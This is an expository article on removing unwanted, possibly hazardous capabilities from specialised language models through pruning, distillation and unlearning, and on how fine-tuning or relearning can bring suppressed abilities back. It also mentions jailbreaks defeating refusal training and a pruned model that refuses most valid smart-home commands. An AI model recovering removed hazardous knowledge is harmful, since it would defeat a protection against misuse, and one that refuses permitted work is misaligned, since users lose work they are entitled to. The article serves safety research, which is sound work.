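# Removing Unwanted Capabilities from Task-Specific Models: Unlearning, Ablation and What They Leave Behind

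## Task-specific models and what removing a capability means

A task-specific model is a neural network built for one job or domain, such as sorting news headlines or translating from German, by fine-tuning, pruning or distilling a more general model. It usually inherits abilities that the job does not need, some of which may be dangerous. For example, a headline sorter made from a general chatbot can still retain a good deal of knowledge about virology. Researchers try to remove such abilities by further training (unlearning), by switching off parts of the network (ablation), or by training a new network to copy only the wanted behaviour. Whether they succeed depends heavily on what counts as success. A model's capabilities are what it can do when well prompted or lightly trained, which is often much more than it does by default.

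### From a general model to a specialist

Developers rarely train specialists from nothing. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that today's domain-specific models are typically general models with fine-tuning on top. Fine-tuning is continued training on examples of the job. It adjusts the weights, the numbers a network learns in training, and deletes none of them. A popular cheap version, LoRA, leaves the original weights untouched and learns a small correction beside them. For a weight matrix $W$, the specialist computes with

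$$W_{\text{eff}} = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are thin matrices of low rank $r$ and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. Subtract the correction and the general model is back. Longer training on a narrow domain can also leave the rest much as it was. In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), 400 million tokens (word fragments) of US securities filings improved two small models on such filings, while their loss on general text moved by only about 0.01. Average loss is a coarse gauge of any single ability, but it gives no sign of the general material fading.

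Pruning does delete things. Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, describe a complete case from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They wanted a model that sorts financial headlines into 35 event classes, and they began with Qwen3-32B, an open general model of 32 billion parameters. Depth pruning took out whole layers, or blocks. Width pruning took out neurons and attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in a text. To choose among blocks, they gave block $i$ the score

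$$BI_i = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(X_i, X_{i+1})\right],$$

where $X_i$ is the network's internal state on entering the block and $X_{i+1}$ the state on leaving it. A block that barely turns the state scores near zero and goes first. By alternating cuts with repair training they got down to 16% of the original parameters. The score measures how much a block does. It has no term for what a developer would like to be rid of.

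Developers can also remove experts from mixture-of-experts models. Experts are interchangeable sub-networks within a layer, and a router sends each token to a few of them. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) describes translation models made from two open models, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B-A3B, by removing a share of the experts in each layer. When the aim is to disable an ability rather than save memory, this is called ablation. Ablation means setting chosen neurons, heads, experts, weights or directions in the internal state to zero or a constant, or deleting them.

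Distillation trains a second network, the student, to match the outputs of the first, the teacher. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), who named the method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, saw that a teacher's wrong answers carry information. A good image classifier gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it gives to a carrot. To make such small differences count, they divided the teacher's raw scores $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning them into probabilities:

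$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

A higher $T$ spreads the probability more evenly over the possible answers. A language model produces a distribution of this kind, over its whole vocabulary, at every position in a text. The distillation loss in Ghita and colleagues' work is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between teacher and student, averaged over the $L$ positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \text{KL}\left(p_{t,k}\,\|\,p_{s,k}\right), \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

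Here $p_{t,k}$ and $p_{s,k}$ are the teacher's and the student's distributions at position $k$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and grows large when the student assigns little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average divergence.

A student model can learn more than its training examples show. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits without showing the student any pictures of a 3. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. After the researchers raised a single parameter, the student's bias towards the answer "3", it got 98.6% of them right. It had evidently learned from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to 3 on pictures of other digits. This was a small image network, and a 3 has far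 more in common with an 8 than virology has with financial headlines, so the figure shouldn't be applied to language models. But the result does show that a student can acquire an ability even when the transfer data contains no examples of it.

### Why developers would want the surplus gone

The usual reason to remove a capability is to prevent misuse. Developers mostly guard against misuse by training models to refuse harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, note that adversarial prompts (jailbreaks) bypass such training, and they argue that a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In security terms, removing a capability reduces the attack surface, because a successful attack might reach any ability in the weights. Many of those abilities are unnecessary for a task-specific model's work.

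Removing a capability should also do less damage to a task-specific model's usefulness. Li and colleagues worry that unlearning cybersecurity knowledge may harm defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest that providers keep an unrestricted model for approved users. That concern doesn't apply to a model that sorts headlines, since nobody relies on it for penetration testing. A model that reviews code for security holes is a harder case, because finding the holes and exploiting them draw on the same knowledge.

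Michaud and colleagues make a broader case for narrow models. A coding assistant holds a lot of knowledge that coding doesn't require, and a smaller network without it would be cheaper to run. The smaller network might also have fewer capabilities relevant to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and its internal workings might be easier to understand. It might be easier to verify too, meaning to prove or systematically check that it has some property. More speculatively, they suggest that an ecosystem of narrow tools might lower the risk of people losing control of AI, because acting autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills. These arguments are motivation for the work, not findings from it. The experiments, on pruning among other things, examine how to make narrow models and don't test whether such models are safer.

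Training a model only on data for its narrow task sometimes fails. In Michaud and colleagues' synthetic task, a network had to tell whether the number of ones among 16 chosen bits was odd or even, a problem that breaks down into four easier ones of four bits each. When training included the easier problems, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard one within two billion samples, but none of 40 did when trained on the hard problem alone. The researchers call the task contrived and note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad range of text. Still, if many real skills build on one another in this way, the practical way to get a good specialist model is to train a general one first, which will also learn capabilities the specialist doesn't need.

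The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary of security terms defines *least privilege* as restricting users, and the processes acting for them, to the minimum access that their tasks require. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) argue in *No More, No Less* that deployed language models almost never follow this principle. Every user gets the same weights behind the same interface. Alignment training, output filters and steering of internal activations change what the model tends to produce, but the computations behind an unwanted ability stay encoded in the weights, where some prompt may still trigger them. The paper proposes a control that limits how much of each weight matrix a given request can use. This control is reversible by design, so it restricts access to the ability without removing it and is of little help once someone else has the weights.

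### Forget sets, retain sets and the oracle model

Removal starts from a trained network that has both the wanted and the unwanted abilities. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, call this network the reference model. The forget set contains examples of the capability to be removed, and the retain set contains examples of the capabilities to be kept. In one of their experiments, the forget set held multiplication and division problems and the retain set held addition and subtraction problems. A good method produces a model that scores high on the retained tasks and low on the forgotten ones, even after a tester has worked to bring the forgotten ability out. Any forgotten ability the tester does bring out is the residual capability.

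To judge whether a model's performance on an unwanted capability is low enough, Lee and colleagues compare it with an oracle model, which is trained on the reference model's data after everything directly related to that capability has been perfectly filtered out. The oracle never acquired the capability, so it shows what complete removal would look like. They could build one for the arithmetic experiment because they had trained the reference model themselves. The maker of a typical task-specific model can't, because the unwanted capability usually comes from the general model's original training, and a company that has downloaded an open model has neither the data nor the budget to repeat that training without the unwanted material.

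The older meaning of "unlearning" comes from privacy, where the task is to erase the influence of particular training records. The training data is split into a forget set and a retain set, and the target is the model that training on the retain set alone would have produced. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, would reserve it for that sense. Most work on capabilities uses the term more loosely, for any further training meant to remove a capability from a model, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

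Removing the influence of training data can leave a model's capabilities intact. If a model is retrained without one patient's medical record, it can diagnose that patient's disease exactly as well as before, and the removal is still a complete success for privacy purposes. *Position* makes a similar point about text: a retrained model may still give some probability to the deleted outputs if the remaining data hold the same information. A hazardous capability rarely depends on any one record. Thousands of documents contribute to it, and nobody has a full list of them, so a removal method has to generalise from samples. Li and colleagues therefore excluded their test questions from the data used for unlearning.

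### Suppression and removal

Suppression hides a capability that the weights still hold, while removal leaves nothing in the weights from which anyone could recover it. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) gives a simple example in which a network reports which attributes an input has, and further training stops it from reporting attribute B but not A. The B output is now small, either because the network no longer detects B or only because its last step weakens the signal. The test is whether a small change restores the network's ability to tell inputs with B from inputs without it. A higher B output is not enough, because an output that is high for every input detects nothing. When Hinton and colleagues raised their digit-classifying student model's bias towards "3", its errors over all ten digits fell from 206 to 109, so it could already tell threes from other digits.

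Authors sometimes treat the distinction as a matter of degree. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a series of levels, with behavioural suppression at the lowest and weakened internal representations above it. It places most gradient-based unlearning methods at the lowest level.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, offer an exact criterion. Take a question such as whether the founding year of the World Health Organization (WHO) was 1948 or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, treated as a random variable, and let $\theta$ be the weights after the original training. Those weights depend on $Y$, since the training text would have read differently had the answer been different. Let $U$ be the unlearning process, so that $U(\theta)$ are the treated weights. The process has removed the information if and only if

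$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other.

The WHO was founded in 1948. Suppose there were a second world where it was founded in 1949 and every document reflected that, and developers in both worlds trained a model and then applied the same unlearning process. Someone is given one of the two resulting models and can examine it in any way. If they can identify which world it came from more accurately than by guessing, the weights still contain information about the founding year. This test counts only differences that depend on the founding year, not chance differences between training runs.

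This standard is demanding. A model that refuses to discuss the WHO fails it if the date can still be recovered from the model. A model that unlearning has trained to always give the wrong year also fails, because when there are only two options, anyone can infer the right year from a consistently wrong answer.

Deeb and Roger apply the criterion only to questions whose answers are practically impossible to guess. A little general knowledge is enough to rule out the WHO having been founded a million years ago, and an unlearning method shouldn't have to destroy general knowledge to pass. This restriction makes the criterion suit facts better than skills. A multiplication problem has no alternative answer that could have been true, and a model that can add already has part of what it needs to work out multiplication. The oracle model is a more natural standard for skills, because it also keeps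 whatever the retained abilities make easy to rebuild.

Nobody can compute this mutual information for a real model, because there is only one world to train in. Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining a treated model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others that are independent of those. In any such test, high accuracy shows that the information was there, but accuracy near chance shows only that the test did not recover it.

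### Two benchmarks and the relearning test

Much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities comes from scores on WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry by Li and colleagues. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge and leave out the most sensitive material. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The models scored about the same on these as on the public set, both before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues take a low score as a sign that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The same paper introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning),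 a method that, in the form Lee and colleagues test, pushes the network's internal activations towards a random direction on examples of the material to be forgotten.

Researchers usually measure general knowledge with MMLU, a test of 15,908 questions across 57 subjects that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). People recruited online without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90%.

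Both benchmarks offer four answers to each question, so blind guessing scores about 25%, and unlearning can remove only the points a model scores above that. Zephyr-7B, one of the models in the WMDP study, began at 65.5% on the biology questions but only 42.9% on the cybersecurity ones, which leaves less than 18 points to remove. A score well below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can somehow identify it.

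An MMLU average can also hide serious damage to a single subject. If accuracy on virology, for example, falls from 60% to 25% and the other 56 subjects hold steady, the average over subjects falls by only about 0.6 points, which can be mistaken for noise. MMLU may also be the wrong test for a task-specific model. A headline sorter only needs to keep its ability to sort headlines, and its developer may have wanted its MMLU score to fall.

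Neither benchmark alone distinguishes suppression from removal. A relearning test provides more evidence by fine-tuning the treated model, often on examples from the forget set, and measuring how fast or how far the capability returns. Where an oracle model exists, it gets the same fine-tuning for comparison. Any network can eventually learn the material, so only relearning that is faster than the oracle's learning suggests that something remains in the weights.

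## What specialising a model removes by itself

Fine-tuning a model for one job mostly doesn't remove its other abilities by itself. Heavy pruning can reduce general test scores to the level of guessing, but it removes parts based on what the job needs, regardless of whether they support dangerous abilities. Researchers have also rarely checked how much of the lost ability a little retraining would restore.

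### The headline classifier, size by size

Ghita and colleagues measured general knowledge at each stage of making NVIDIA's headline sorter. All their training data came from finance. The teacher model, Qwen3-32B, labelled about 485,000 synthetic headlines and generated reasoning for each label.

They first trained the unpruned model on 200,000 of these examples. Its MMLU score fell from 83.61 to about 82. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version on which guessing scores about 10%, fell from 65.54 to between 57 and 59. They conclude that the training did no material damage to general knowledge, which is fair for MMLU but a little generous for MMLU-Pro.

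Pruning removed far more. After being cut to half its size, and before any repair training, the model scored 40.30 on MMLU and 17.17 on MMLU-Pro. On MMLU, it kept about a quarter of its original margin above guessing.

The next step, repair training, could move general knowledge in either direction. When the researchers trained a LoRA correction on the class labels alone, MMLU stayed near the pruned level. When they distilled on the labels alone, updating the weights of all the remaining layers, it fell further, and more data made it worse. Training on the teacher's written reasoning as well as its labels raised it. A reasoning trace has far more tokens than a label, so they balanced the two with the loss

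$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{trace}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5,$$

where each $\bar{\ell}$ is an average over the tokens of that part. A student that reached 50% in two rounds of pruning and distillation with this loss scored 51.42 on MMLU, about 11 points above the model that had been cut to that size and not repaired.

Surprisingly, explanations of financial headlines restored knowledge of other subjects. Ghita and colleagues suggest that the traces keep the student close to the teacher's broader distribution of outputs. That could work as it did for Hinton and colleagues' digit classifier, which learned about threes from the teacher's small probabilities. But the gain also appeared with LoRA, where the student saw only the text of the traces, not the teacher's probabilities, and with the most data LoRA recovered more than full distillation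 did. Since text about dividend cuts teaches very little virology, much of the recovered knowledge was probably still in the pruned network, which had lost the ability to use it. If so, the score of 40.30 understated how much knowledge the weights held.

The table shows one schedule of deeper cuts, which removed 21% of the model's original size in each of four rounds. The job score is macro F1, an average over the 35 classes that penalises both missed headlines and wrongly assigned ones. A perfect score is 1.

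| Share of original size | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Job score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, trained on finance | about 82 | 57–59 | 0.85 |
| 79% | 76.46 | 54.21 | 0.77 |
| 58% | 62.06 | 33.94 | 0.75 |
| 37% | 40.90 | 13.95 | 0.62 |
| 16% | 26.93 | 8.95 | 0.78 |

At 16% the model has 5.2 billion parameters and still sorts headlines well, but its general knowledge scores are close to chance. Other schedules gave similar results, with MMLU between 25.5 and 26.4 and a job score of 0.76 or 0.77. The number of rounds made little difference to the final MMLU score, so the loss of general knowledge seems to depend more on the model's final size than on how it was reduced to that size. Of all the results on narrowing a model, this one comes closest to removing capabilities without a separate removal step.

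But a score near chance can have more than one cause. On another schedule, the job score collapsed to 0.10 when the model reached 36% of its original size, then recovered to 0.73 after the next round, even though that round shrank the model to 22%. During the collapse, the probability the model assigned to the correct classes stayed in line with the other schedules. Ghita and colleagues think the model may have stopped producing properly formatted labels, and they leave open how to tell such failures from real loss of knowledge. An MMLU score of 27 could also reflect such a failure.

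They ran no relearning test, didn't measure hazardous knowledge separately, and studied only one teacher model on one short classification task. The small headline classifier may have permanently lost its knowledge of virology, but its test scores don't show whether it has.

### Skills that share neurons

Pruning would remove unwanted skills cleanly if each skill had its own neurons. Michaud and colleagues examined how far this holds. They gave each prunable group of weights $g$, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron, an *ablation score*:

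$$s_g = \left|\,\bar{L}(\theta_{\setminus g}) - \bar{L}(\theta)\,\right|.$$

Here $\bar{L}$ is the average loss on data for the narrow job, $\theta$ are the original weights and $\theta_{\setminus g}$ are the same weights with group $g$ set to zero. The score is the size of the change in that loss when the group goes. They removed the lowest-scoring groups first. In large networks, testing every group takes too long, so they estimated the change from the gradient:

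$$\hat{s}_g = \left|\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i\,\frac{\partial \bar{L}}{\partial\theta_i}\right|.$$

Both scores use only data from the job, so a neuron that serves both the job and an unwanted skill gets a high score and stays.

They tried this first on a small network trained on the odd-or-even task. It had learned six simple problems of three bits each and two composite problems, each combining three of the simple ones. They treated one composite problem as the skill to keep and the other as the unwanted skill. They then pruned as much of the network as they could while 1,000 steps of retraining still restored 98% accuracy on the skill to keep. In many of the pruned networks, a little further training also restored part of the unwanted skill. A thousand steps on composite examples are too few to learn such a problem from scratch, so part of the mechanism for it must have survived the pruning.

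The result varied with the random seed. In some networks, the two skills were separate enough that pruning for one destroyed the other beyond recovery. A developer could not tell which kind of network they had without testing for the unwanted skill.

Michaud and colleagues then added a step before pruning. They trained the network for 10,000 steps on the job alone, with a *group lasso* penalty on its weights:

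$$\min_\theta\ \bar{L}(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}.$$

The penalty adds up the lengths of the groups' weight vectors. Because it uses lengths and not their squares, the pressure on a group doesn't weaken as the group shrinks, so groups that contribute little to the task go to zero. After this training, the researchers could prune more of the network and could not recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. The method needed no forget set, since the training data contained no examples of the unwanted skill. But the network was tiny, and its two skills had no simple problems in common.

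The language-model experiment was less encouraging. It trained Llama-3.2-1B, an open model of about a billion parameters, to predict Python code. Group lasso training made the model easier to prune, at a slight loss in performance, but pruning without it and then retraining on Python was more efficient. After half the neurons and 20% of the dimensions of the main internal state were removed, 5,365 steps of retraining brought the loss back to its original level of about 1.3 nats per token. A model with the same amount removed at random reached 1.301 after the same number of steps.

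Michaud and colleagues read this as a sign that the network has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least none that their score can identify. A poor score may be part of the explanation. On a log scale, the gradient estimate correlated at 0.80 with the true ablation score for neurons, but at only 0.05 for dimensions of the internal state. Either way, if random cuts work as well as chosen ones, choosing by score did little to preserve the model's Python ability, and there is no reason to expect that it removed other abilities. The researchers tested the pruned models only on Python, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so the experiment doesn't show how much knowledge of chemistry, for example, the Python specialist retained.

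In the same paper, a pruned Llama-3.2-1B predicted Python better than a fresh network of the same size distilled from an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the same amount of data, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer pruning. Unlike the fresh network, however, the pruned model inherits old weights, along with whatever else they encode.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, measured how much general ability survived specialisation. Their method cuts a neuron only if it matters little for the chosen language, domain and task. They removed 25% of Llama3-8B this way without retraining. Averaged over several specialised models, the MMLU score fell from 63.1 to 54.7, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 58.3% to 37.0%. This was a success for their goal of preserving general skills, but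 it also shows how much a specialised model can keep when the goal is to remove those skills.

At the same 25% pruning level, three methods that did not account for the intended task lowered MMLU scores to between 24 and 29. They also lowered the average score on the specialised models' multilingual tests from 46.7 to between 7 and 16, while Zhao and colleagues' method lowered it to 38.9.

### Specialists made by removing experts

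Mixture-of-experts models look more promising because their layers are already divided into separable parts. *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* makes translation models by running translations through the network, recording how much weight the router gives each expert, and keeping the most heavily used ones. It keeps more experts in the layers where the routing for other languages differs most from the routing for English.

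The experts were chosen using German, Japanese, Bengali and Egyptian Arabic. The pruned models could still translate Russian, Spanish and Mandarin, and quality in these languages declined at about the same rate as in the four chosen ones. With half of GPT-OSS-20B's experts removed and no retraining, average quality on a standard test fell from 0.942 to 0.930 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of the five languages in that average were not used to choose the experts. This is welcome in a translator, but it also means that an ability nobody asked to keep can survive because it relies on the same parts of the model as the intended task.

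With 87.5% of its experts removed, the model failed on every input, but it scored 0.871 after fine-tuning on 10,000 translations produced by the original model. The researchers believe that pruning had mainly disrupted the model's ability to complete a task, since less heavily pruned versions often looped or produced malformed output but could translate well when they did finish, though they caution that the finished outputs are a biased sample. Complete failure at a task is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost the ability. The study tested only translation, so it is unknown whether GPT-OSS's other abilities survived.

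He, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is MoE*, tested a specialist outside its field. They scored the parts of Qwen1.5-MoE, an open model, on 128 maths problems from GSM8K and removed half of the expert weights. Their importance score is the average squared gradient of the model's log-probability for the correct text,

$$\hat{F}_\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,y)}\left(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right)^2,$$

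which is large for weights whose small changes would alter the answer a lot. One version removed whole experts. The other kept every expert and removed half of its internal dimensions. The table gives percentages, and the knowledge column averages MMLU and two Chinese tests of the same kind.

| Model | GSM8K maths | Knowledge | Code | Mixed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.9 | 59.8 | 28.6 | 30.7 |
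| Half the experts removed | 18.0 | 38.7 | 5.8 | 24.6 |
| Half of each expert removed | 35.0 | 49.4 | 5.6 | 24.2 |

The second method made a good maths specialist by this measure, and the model did lose some of its other abilities. When the researchers instead scored the dimensions on data matched to each test, the model kept 58.0 on knowledge and 20.9 on code. But these were the wrong losses for safety, because the maths specialist lost most of its coding ability and kept about 70% of its margin above guessing on factual knowledge, which is what WMDP measures. Removing whole experts took away more knowledge, but also half of the maths score.

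Another experiment by He and colleagues suggests why code declines more than knowledge. When they zeroed just 12 of the model's 1.35 million expert dimensions, GSM8K fell to 0.8% and code to 10.7%, but knowledge only to 56.7%. This weakened the middle layers' attention to the first token, which helps keep long outputs stable. That stability would matter more for a maths solution or a program, which takes many steps, than for a one-step multiple-choice answer. They conclude that abilities are spread across the experts but concentrated in a small share of each one's dimensions. Removing an expert therefore discards some dimensions that the job needs along with some that it doesn't.

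Amazon researchers Zhang, Lange and colleagues took expert removal furthest in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026). They removed 70% of the experts from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and fine-tuned the remaining model on about 50,000 smart-home commands. Accuracy fell by 0.37%, which was not statistically significant. The model still had about 12.5 billion parameters, more than twice as many as NVIDIA's smallest headline sorter, at 16% of full size, and each token still passed through eight experts. The study tested the model only on smart-home commands.

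The same study shows how tests based on refusal can mislead. When Zhang and colleagues pruned half of Qwen3-4B, a smaller model without experts, one method left it refusing 80.8% of the valid commands in one test set, up from 7.7% before pruning. It also withheld action on 99.9% of impossible commands, so a test using only those would have made it look careful. A test made up only of dangerous requests could mislead in the same way, because a damaged model that refuses nearly everything will pass it.

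### What ordinary fine-tuning leaves behind

Many specialised models are never pruned, but fine-tuning alone often makes a model worse at things it used to do. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Despite the name, experiments on small models mostly suggest that the old ability is still there.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to count the letter *a* in strings from an artificial grammar, among other tasks. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*, so the network could count *a* and add one. Its accuracy at counting *a* collapsed, but removing 5 to 15 neurons, chosen to improve the old task, restored that ability and damaged its ability to count *b*. They called the thin layer that fine-tuning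 had added over the old skill a *wrapper*. The wrapper was clearest after fine-tuning with a small learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step moves the weights. With a larger learning rate, and little practice at counting *b* during the original training, the old count became harder to read from the network's internal state.

They also tried a more natural case, using small models that write children's stories. The original training included stories with plot twists, and the fine-tuning data left them out. After fine-tuning, 44% or 69% of the models' stories still had a twist, depending on the learning rate. Retraining on twists for 30 steps raised these figures to 81% and 88%. A control model whose original training had included no twists went from 12% to 31% in the same number of steps, and needed 3,000 to reach 81%. The control serves as the oracle model, and the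 gap at 30 steps shows that leaving twists out of the fine-tuning data had not removed the ability to write them.

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned for a limited time, so longer training might have fully removed the unwanted capability. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, tracked fine-tuning for much longer. They invented a language in which each symbol expands into a pair of symbols, and each of those into another pair, until four levels of expansion produce a string of 16 tokens. In their main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They trained a network on the whole language, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. The other three were absent from the fine-tuning text, much as virology is absent when a chatbot is fine-tuned to sort headlines.

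The network soon stopped producing the missing expansions, and their share in its output fell from a half to nearly zero. To see whether it still understood them, the researchers took a text $x$, swapped one expansion for a missing synonym to get $Rx$, and compared the network's internal states on the two:

$$q = \frac{1}{d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{h}(x)\cdot\hat{h}(Rx)\right],$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the standardised internal state and $d$ its number of dimensions. A value near 1 means that the network treats the synonyms as equivalent. It stayed near 1 long after the missing expansions had vanished from the output, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the network could also still use a missing expansion in its input to predict what came next.

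Luo and colleagues explain the delay by two kinds of movement in the weights. Their training algorithm, Adam, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, however large or small the gradient is. If the steps all point the same way, a weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If their directions are random, it travels only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The time needed to cover a fixed distance is therefore

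$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^2}.$$

When the fine-tuning was repeated at three learning rates, the time taken for the output to change was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time taken for the internal representation to decay was inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate. At a tenth of the learning rate, the output therefore takes ten times as long to change and the representation a hundred times as long to decay. So the fine-tuning data steadily pushes the old behaviour out of the output, but the representation behind it is lost only through accumulated noise. Fine-tuning at a low learning rate, which is common in practice, lengthens the period in which an ability is hidden but intact.

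*Weight decay*, a common technique that pulls all weights towards zero, can make the representations disappear sooner. Pulling the weights towards their original values instead can delay or prevent this. The group lasso penalty also pulls weights towards zero, which may help explain why it destroyed the unwanted skill in Michaud and colleagues' small networks, but neither paper tests that connection.

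Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern with real text when they trained an eight-layer model on English and French and then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before the hundredth step, but its internal representation of French began to break down only after that. It recovered French immediately if they put French back into the training data before the breakdown, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. Results were similar for English and Turkish, which have less in common. When they fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, to use particular formatting styles, they saw the same separation between output and internal representation in only some cases.

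The figure of a hundred steps comes from one small model with particular settings, and is not a reliable rule for commercial models. NVIDIA's full-size model kept an MMLU score of about 82 after training on 200,000 financial examples, so it had not reached the point where general knowledge breaks down. A small model might reach it sooner. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) points out that a small model trained on a very large dataset may have little spare capacity, and might have to overwrite old information to learn anything new.

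Developers usually want specialised models to stay generally competent, so they work to prevent this kind of loss. The same paper finds that mixing some of the original training data back in greatly reduces forgetting. *HyperRepair* (2026) describes a way to recover general capabilities after domain fine-tuning by adding a switchable repair pathway beside the fine-tuned weights. Neither technique is designed to exclude dangerous capabilities, so a developer who uses one may preserve the unwanted abilities along with the useful ones.

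## Unlearning by further training

Specialising a model rarely removes an unwanted ability, so a developer who wants it gone usually has to train against it. Unlearning methods continue the training on a forget set and a retain set together, and nearly all of them minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}(\theta) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{r}}(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{f}}$ is computed on the forget set, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{r}}$ on the retain set, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The methods differ mainly in the forget term. It determines what the model produces in place of the old answer, which can be anything from a polite refusal to gibberish.

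### Gradient difference and maximum entropy

Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the correct continuation $y$ of a text $x$. Gradient difference keeps that loss on the retain set and reverses its sign on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

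The developer needs the forbidden text itself, plus some ordinary text. Without the retain term the method is called gradient ascent.

Because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, training can keep lowering the total loss by making the forbidden text less likely, however unlikely it already is, and this soon damages everything else. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, observed this on TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and then tried to unlearn some of them. When the target was 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth step, where the model was closest to one that had never seen those authors, and then got much worse. This happened with or without a retain term. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from case to case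 with no clear pattern.

The damage from unlearning is most visible in a model's fluency. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used gradient difference to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a general chat model. Its accuracy on WMDP biology questions fell from 70% to 25%, the level expected from random guessing. But its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, also fell, from 0.78 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

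Maximum entropy avoids the runaway by giving the forget term a fixed target. On forget examples, it trains the model towards the uniform distribution $u$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ME}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\text{KL}\left(u\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

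A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show the difference. Suppose that on a forget example the model gives probability 0.7 to the forbidden token A, 0.2 to B and 0.1 to C. For simplicity, let training adjust the three raw scores directly with a learning rate of 1, and leave out the retain term, which acts on other texts. Gradient difference then changes the scores by

$$\Delta z = p - (1,0,0) = (-0.3,\ +0.2,\ +0.1),$$

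and maximum entropy changes them by

$$\Delta z = u - p = (-0.37,\ +0.13,\ +0.23).$$

Turning the new scores back into probabilities, and repeating the step, gives these rounded values:

| | A (forbidden) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gradient difference, 1 step | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Gradient difference, 5 steps | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| Maximum entropy, 1 step | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
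| Maximum entropy, 5 steps | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

After one step, gradient difference and maximum entropy give similar results. After five steps, gradient difference has reduced A's probability to nearly zero, yet its push on A's score has grown from 0.3 to 0.98 and will never fade. Maximum entropy slows down as each token's probability approaches one third, and stops there.

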